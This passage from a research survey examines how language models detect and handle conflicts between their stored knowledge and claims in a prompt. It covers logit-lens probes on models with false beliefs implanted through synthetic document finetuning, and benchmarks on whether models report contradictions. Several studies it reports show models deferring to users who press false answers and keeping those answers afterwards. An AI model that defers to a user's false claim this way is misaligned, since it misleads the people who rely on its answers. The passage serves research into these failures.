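Here *h*ₗ is the residual stream after layer *l*, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and *U* is the unembedding matrix. The matrix *J*ₗ approximates how a small change in *h*ₗ would change the final residual stream. The researchers fitted one matrix for each of layers 8 to 32 of the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, using 24 general texts unrelated to the claims.

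They then counted how many of the ten highest-ranked tokens were on a list of falsity words. The list had 15 English words, such as "false", "incorrect" and "mistaken", and 35 Chinese ones, because Qwen models often use Chinese words internally. They took the count at the end of the tag, after the model had processed the whole claim but before it reached the user's question. The table shows the average count over layers 16 to 28.

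| Model | Claim in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained by SDF on one false claim | The same claim | 0.006 |
| Trained by SDF on one false claim | False claims implanted in other models | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept claims in the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept claims in the tag | False | 0.013 |

The original model's result is the best evidence so far that a model can register a conflict between a statement and its stored knowledge. The signal appeared before the model started to answer, and nothing in the prompt indicated that the claim was false. The signal also consists of relevant words, whereas a probe finds whatever direction best separates two sets of examples. In the SDF models, by comparison, training on one claim removed the signal for that claim but left much of it for others.

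The words could be missing after training because the model no longer treated the claim as false, or because it represented falsehood in a new form that the old lens could not decode. Sutradhar and Roger tested the second possibility by fitting a new lens to each trained model. With these lenses, the counts for true and false claims still differed by at most 0.004, so a poorly fitting lens is unlikely to be the cause. However, a lens that decodes only words could still miss a representation that doesn't correspond to any word on the list.

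The tag itself had a large effect on the trained models. In a test with simple false statements, their counts were between 0.31 and 0.34 when the statement stood alone in the system prompt and at most 0.01 when it was inside the tag. The original model's counts were 1.74 and 1.46, respectively. The trained models could still represent such statements as false, but the tag suppressed this. The readout therefore seems to follow what the model treats as true in the current context, much like the truth probes on implanted facts, and would not reliably reveal a contradiction that the context had led the model to disregard.

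The number of falsity words was also a poor guide to how firmly a trained model held a particular claim. After users told the model twice that it was wrong, it still held to the false claim in 47 percent of conversations, but it was no more likely to do so for claims with fewer falsity words (a correlation of 0.03). A version trained further with a penalty for any mention of the tag did show the expected relationship (−0.37).

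Of the models in these experiments, the SDF models come closest to the Cavalli case. Like Slocum and colleagues' gravity model, they may still contain the original answer alongside the implanted one. If they do, its presence alone was not enough to produce falsity words when the models processed their implanted claims. The researchers did not test whether the original answers had survived, so the comparison is only suggestive.

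### Telling contradiction from its rivals

Any of these signals might mark a contradiction, but each could have a simpler cause. The model might have low confidence in its answer, or the person or statement might be unfamiliar. The signal could also come from how the researchers built the examples, for instance if a swapped name doesn't fit its passage. In Pham and colleagues' data, people with a conflict also had twice as many biographies as people without one, so a probe could separate the two groups by how often their names occurred.

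One experiment could test all four explanations by training a model on five groups of invented people. The table shows where a signal should appear if each explanation is correct.

| Group | Contradiction | Low confidence | Unfamiliarity | Number of biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One biography | No | No | No | No |
| Two biographies naming the same university | No | No | No | Yes |
| Two biographies naming different universities, for someone who took a degree at each | No | Yes | No | Yes |
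| Two biographies naming different universities, each as the only one attended | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No biography | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The comparison between the third and fourth groups matters most. In both, the model should split its probability between two universities whose names occur equally often in training, but the answers exclude each other only in the fourth. A probe that separated these groups would be detecting more than the competition between answers that appears in the last layers. To prevent the probe from relying on phrases like "only university", researchers should use test prompts that are identical in form and test it on a relation absent from the probe's training, such as birthplace or employer.

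Researchers could also vary whether the two stored answers conflict without changing the answers themselves. One prompt could begin by stating that Cavalli attended exactly one university, and another that he attended two. A signal for contradiction should be stronger after the first prompt, while a signal for low confidence should change less, since both universities remain equally well supported as answers. The statement that he attended exactly one university plays the role of the sentence *s* in the formal theories, which makes *u* and *o* incompatible.

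A control for conflicts between prompt and memory should keep the passage fixed and change the memory. Suppose a model has learned Ukopnwm, and a probe reports a conflict when the model reads a passage that names Ohfgrgr. The researchers could train a second copy of the model on Ohfgrgr instead and give it the same passage. If the probe still reported a conflict, it would be responding to the text. A third copy that had never learned about Cavalli would separate contradiction from unfamiliarity. Clemente and colleagues included novel statements in their classifier for a similar reason, but the classifier did well using output probabilities alone, so low probability needs a separate control. The researchers should therefore choose or train the second and third models so that the passage is about equally probable under both.

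A signal that passed these tests could still be a by-product with no influence on the answer. To test this, researchers could take the activations that distinguish the fourth group from the third and add them while the model processes a prompt about someone with two compatible degrees. If the model began to treat the two universities as alternatives, for instance by denying one after naming the other, the signal would be functioning as a rule that only one answer can be right. If both names only became less probable, the signal would be closer to a general reduction in confidence.

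## Whether models report a contradiction or simply pick a side

Suppose a model has learned that Cavalli studied at Ukopnwm, and a user pastes in a text saying he studied at Ohfgrgr, then asks where he studied. The model can answer from the text, answer from memory, give both answers, ask which source to rely on, or decline to answer. If it follows either source without comment, the user doesn't learn that the two disagree, even if the model's activations contained a signal of the disagreement.

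Most benchmarks have no category for a response that reports the conflict. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) labels each response as the planted false answer, the correct answer, an abstention or some other error. Jeripity Venkata records whether a response followed the document, kept the model's trained answer or did neither. In one condition, 25.5 percent of DeepSeek V3's responses were "neither", a category that combines hedging and refusal.

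In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) grade written answers with a rubric that rewards reporting a conflict. Suppose one source gives the age of the world's oldest person as 115 and another as 117. A response is correct if it attributes the two ages to different sources or says that either could be right. It is partly correct if it gives only one age or favors one, and incorrect if it says that she is both 115 and 117. This last rule separates reporting a contradiction from merely repeating both answers. Such a rubric is difficult to automate. GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than they agreed with each other. It marked one response wrong for repeating a passage's advice to treat toothache with motor oil, although the response matched the reference answer.

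### Why early studies disagreed

In 2021 Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced the right answer in a passage with another name, and models kept their trained answer about 47 percent of the time. In 2024 Jian Xie and colleagues gave models fluent passages written to support a false answer, and the models followed them about 96 percent of the time. If Longpre's models always gave one answer or the other, they followed the passage 53 percent of the time, which is 43 points below Xie's result. Jeripity Venkata reports a gap of 49 points, but that figure subtracts the rate of keeping the old answer from the rate of accepting the new one.

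Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that researchers had studied three different situations. When a model is given one document, the quality of the evidence matters most, and a swapped name often fits badly with the rest of its passage. When the model's own answer is also a candidate, the outcome depends more on how well the model has learned the fact. When the instructions specify which source to use, those instructions matter most. The number of documents also has an effect. In a 2022 study, models given 50 to 100 passages gave a memorised answer less than 4 percent of the time.

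To test this explanation, Jeripity Venkata used 450 questions about obscure and famous subjects, each paired with a false sentence, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of the film *Supercock*. In one version, the false sentence came before the question. In another, the model answered first, and the user then wrote that a new source disagreed. A third version, with 100 questions, included an instruction to the model to use its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in percent.

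| Model | Sentence alone | After answering: obscure | After answering: famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

The instruction clearly had the largest effect on Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini. The effect of having answered first is harder to interpret, because the user's message also announced a disagreement, which could have made the models more careful. Conflict may not fully explain the difference between obscure and famous subjects. Without any document, the models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly, so many of their answers about obscure subjects were probably guesses, and it is reasonable to give up a guess when a document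 contradicts it.

Sun and colleagues varied the task while keeping the conflict the same. They used questions with more than one documented answer. For example, one text gives the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai as fishing, while another lists IT, medicine, engineering and trading. They kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. The model then received a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly.

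When the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage, the conflict made little difference. When GPT-5.2 had to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, it still relied too much on the passage. It was right 89.2 percent of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8 percent with an implausible contradiction and 33.7 percent with a plausible one. When it had to use only the passage, it relied too much on its memory, and its accuracy was about 31 points lower for implausible contradictions than for agreeing passages.

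GPT-5.5 may have done much better in Jeripity Venkata's test partly because of the explicit warning about errors. The questions also differed. Both answers in Sun and colleagues' data came from real sources, so a model might reasonably change its answer.

In two further tasks, the model had to select both answers from four options. Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters almost never did so. When they had to combine a plausible contradicting passage with their own knowledge, they picked exactly the right two options at most 2.1 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 when it received passages for both answers, but this is an F1 score, which gives partial credit. A response that selects one of the two right options and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its score is

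F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

A model that always picked a side could therefore score 67 out of 100 without ever reporting a conflict.

### Noticing, locating and giving both answers

In *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model should notice a conflict, locate it, and give a separate answer from each source. They asked GPT-3.5 to describe 9,083 subjects in about 50 words each, then swapped names in the descriptions to create contradictions.

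When asked whether a description conflicted with its own knowledge, the model caught only 14 percent of the conflicts, though its "yes" answers were almost always right. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share it caught to 64 percent. Locating the conflict was harder, with a best F1 score of 0.62. In the last test, the model was told to answer once from the passage and once from its own knowledge. With a plain prompt, it usually gave only one answer, and it got both right 3 percent of the time. The best prompt raised this to 57 percent.

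Later tests have mostly used documents that contradict each other. *Who's Who* (2024) found that models not told about a conflict generally did better when the documents contained more conflicting answers, which suggests that they missed subtler disagreements. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) tested seven models on 5,781 cases and found that they favoured evidence that came earlier. If a prompt contained both of Cavalli's biographies, a model might name the university given in the first one.

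The best evidence on newer models comes from *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026), which used Gemini 3.5 Flash to judge whether each document supported a claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Software then flagged the claim if some documents supported it and others contradicted it, much as a truth maintenance system would. This procedure found 90 percent of the conflicts in a set of 2,293 examples, and 98 percent of those it flagged were real. However, Gemini never had to detect a conflict itself, because it judged only one document at a time.

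Liu and colleagues then gave other models the conflicting documents for 100 controversial questions and checked the claims in their answers. About half the claims were contested, meaning that at least one document supported the claim and at least one contradicted it. The share was 51 percent for GPT-5.4-Mini, 53 percent for GPT-5.4-Nano and 54 percent for Qwen3-32B. Prompts asking for a balanced answer changed these shares by at most about two percentage points.

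The measure may overstate how often the models ignored a conflict. An answer that gave each side its own sentence could be counted as making two contested claims, particularly if the software separated a claim from words like "some experts say". Liu and colleagues also report the share of relevant documents that contradicted each claim, averaged over all claims. This was 15 percent for GPT-5.4-Mini, so the average for its contested claims can't have been much above 28 percent. The model's claims therefore usually agreed with most of the relevant documents.

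Asking a model to check a document can make it more likely to be misled if the prompt also says which source to follow. Lai and Huang compared a baseline prompt, which told models to resolve conflicts by what they believed, with a "Verify" prompt, which told them to check the passage and then either answer from it or abstain. On events before the models' training cutoffs, false passages misled o4-mini 33.9 percent of the time with the baseline prompt and 87.0 percent with Verify. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 42.7 and 74.8 percent. Verify also reduced GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92.3 to 62.5 percent, mostly because the model abstained.

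The check itself probably did not cause these errors. In a comparison on 902 newer questions, giving the passage priority without a check made models accept more false answers, and adding the check reduced the number in all five models tested. Another prompt, which warned about misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge, restored 82.5 to 98.9 percent of the older correct answers that Verify had displaced. None of these prompts asked models to report both answers, and Verify effectively ruled that out.

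All of these tests put at least one of the conflicting claims in the prompt. To test the Cavalli case, researchers would have to ask a model that had learned both biographies whether its own information about him was consistent.

### Reasoning that mentions the contradiction

Models that write out their reasoning sometimes mention a contradiction unprompted. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this in models that answer questions about images. In one example, the model received a photograph of the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico, and an inserted fact that identified the institution as Brasenose College, Oxford. Its reasoning identified the building correctly and rejected the inserted fact. According to Huang and colleagues, the reasoning in such cases typically describes the image, notes that the fact contradicts it, and then follows the image.

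Written conflicts of this kind can be common when researchers try to provoke them. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, an automated annotator found at least one conflict in 78 to 90 percent of responses, depending on the model.

The pattern was clearest with in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt. Vision-R1, a reasoning model, based its answer on the new fact 57.2 percent of the time when the image was compatible with it, but only 10.8 percent when the image contradicted it. For LLaVA-1.5, an older model that doesn't write out its reasoning, the rate fell from 99.7 to 92.3 percent. Huang and colleagues conclude that the drop is specific to models that can reason against an edit. But the rate also fell for Qwen2.5-VL, from 23.7 to 6.1 percent, and that model has no built-in reasoning either, so written reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

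The benchmark counts these rejections as failures because an edit is supposed to change the answer. Rejecting the fact is still a sensible response to the evidence, since the photograph does show the UNAM library. The model also states the contradiction in its reasoning, which is more than any probe can establish, but it picks a side before it answers.

It is less clear what happens when the new fact is in the weights. Finetuning, LoRA and WISE all left Vision-R1 unable to produce reasoning in its normal format, so there was little to inspect. Gao and colleagues' edited model is a closer example. It recalled the new fact about Harry Kendall Thaw's marriage and then called it fictional.

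Huang and colleagues' own method instead trains a model to accept the inserted fact. For conflicting images, part of the reward depends on whether the reasoning refers to the fact and contains a word such as "however" or "despite". The trained model followed the inserted fact in 96.9 percent of these cases. But a model rewarded for writing "however" may learn to write it without comparing the image with the fact, so its acknowledgements of a conflict are weaker evidence than those of a model without this training.

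### What a written acknowledgement can record

Once a model has written that two claims conflict, it can attend to that sentence when generating every later token. The sentence can include both claims and their sources and dates. Finetuning on the same sentence might not preserve all of this, since the models Mayne and colleagues studied learned claims without the warnings attached to them.

Labels seem to work much better in the context than in training documents. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) took 167 conversations in which a model had accepted a user's false claim and asked the question again. When the history contained the claim as an assertion, along with the model's acceptance, the model repeated the false answer in 70 cases. When the history presented the claim as an explicitly unverified quotation, it did so in 13. The two histories differed by more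 than a single added word, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

The disadvantage is that the record disappears with the context unless an external store supplies it again. Some chat systems also remove the reasoning from earlier turns.

Clearing the context can also discard useful corrections. Whenever a model changed its answer, Dutta and colleagues' software asked the question again in two new conversations and returned an answer only if both agreed. This reduced persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. But in a separate test with genuine corrections, right answers fell from 163 in 200 to none, because the new conversations did not contain the evidence for the correction.

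### How the wording of a belief matters

A user can express the same belief as a plain statement, a question, a rumour or an order. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) turned 3,462 facts into 65,778 false statements, using 19 forms of expression for each fact. The study analysed 16 models with up to about 30 billion parameters, using only facts each model knew.

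After a statement that London is the capital of France, for example, they asked whether London was the capital and, separately, whether Paris was. A model followed the user if it said yes to London and no to Paris, and followed its memory if it gave the opposite answers. The main measure is

context-following rate = user-following responses / (user-following + memory-following responses)

Saying yes to both cities would be a sign that the model had kept two incompatible answers. The formula leaves those responses out.

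Averaged across the models, the most persuasive forms included orders to remember the claim, formal language, appeals to authority, emotional appeals, and sentences addressed to a child, such as one beginning "Okay sweetie". Tentative claims, questions, counterfactuals and reports of someone else's belief were less persuasive than average. Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed the user less often than smaller ones. Instruction-tuned models also generally followed the user less than base models, although the tuned version of Qwen3-8B followed the user about 18 points more than its base version.

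Some of these differences are reasonable. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" doesn't assert that London is the capital, and an appeal to an atlas is at least presented as evidence. "Suppose that London is the capital" is a request to assume the claim, so a later "yes" may not mean that the model accepts it. But talking to a model as if it were a child adds no evidence.

Dutta and colleagues also found that wording had a large effect. They wrote twelve alternative ways for a user to press a false answer and compared them with a standard contradiction. On average, the alternatives reduced how often three models gave in, by 13, 22 and 29 percentage points.

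### Separating deference from revision

When a model repeats a user's claim, that reply alone may not show whether the model has revised its belief or is only deferring, which means agreeing because the user said it. Revising a belief would mean accepting the claim because of the evidence and using it in other answers.

Dutta and colleagues' main experiment tests what happens after a model accepts a false answer under pressure. They selected questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings. A simulated user then pushed a false answer for up to four turns, first contradicting the model, then asserting the answer confidently, repeating it, and appealing to authority. As soon as the model accepted the answer, the researchers saved the conversation and continued it from that point in several ways.

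Llama 3.2 3B gave in on 95.8 percent of its questions and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 92.5 percent. When the researchers asked again in the same conversation, Llama gave the right answer in only 8 percent of the cases where it had given in. The DeepSeek model did so every time, so it had evidently deferred only briefly. The two models had different sets of questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

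Llama's persistence doesn't show that it had revised its belief, because it could have been staying consistent with its earlier words. A controlled follow-up took 46 of Llama's conversations and varied the history before the same final question. Llama answered correctly 16 times with the full history, 42 times when the history contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement, and 41 times in a new conversation.

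Asking again in a new conversation can't show whether the model deferred or revised its belief, because clearing the context removes the effects of both. It shows only that the weights, which the experiment never changed, still support the original answer. A better test keeps the conversation and varies the evidence. Dutta and colleagues did this by presenting a new claim in each of 115 cases where a model had given in. The table shows how many answers were then correct.

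| Model | Cases | True claim, no evidence | True claim, with evidence | False claim, no evidence | False claim, with evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 18 | 18 | 18 | 3 | 12 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 45 | 45 | 44 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52 | 47 | 52 | 2 | 11 |

The models accepted true claims whether or not evidence supported them. Qwen and Llama also answered wrongly in most cases where the prompt included evidence against the false claim. Both results are consistent with deference. DeepSeek-R1 8B made more use of the evidence, but this result is based on only 18 cases. All three models are small, and the researchers selected cases in which the models had already given in once, so the results don't show how often larger models defer.

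Changing the instructions can also help to distinguish following a document from accepting its claim. GPT-5.5 almost always followed a false sentence placed before the question, but did so only 6 percent of the time when told to use its own knowledge with the sentence still in the prompt. Following the sentence had therefore not changed what the model would give as its own answer. DeepSeek V3 followed the sentence 71 percent of the time under the same instruction, which could mean that it accepted the claim or that it was worse at following the instruction.

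Another approach would be to test whether the model applies the claim to a related question. After a user says that Cavalli studied at Ohfgrgr, the researcher could ask which university's reunion Cavalli should attend, without repeating the claim. The researcher could then reveal that the user had confused Cavalli with a cousin. A model that had revised its belief should first name Ohfgrgr and then return to Ukopnwm, while one that had only deferred to the user might name Ukopnwm from the start.
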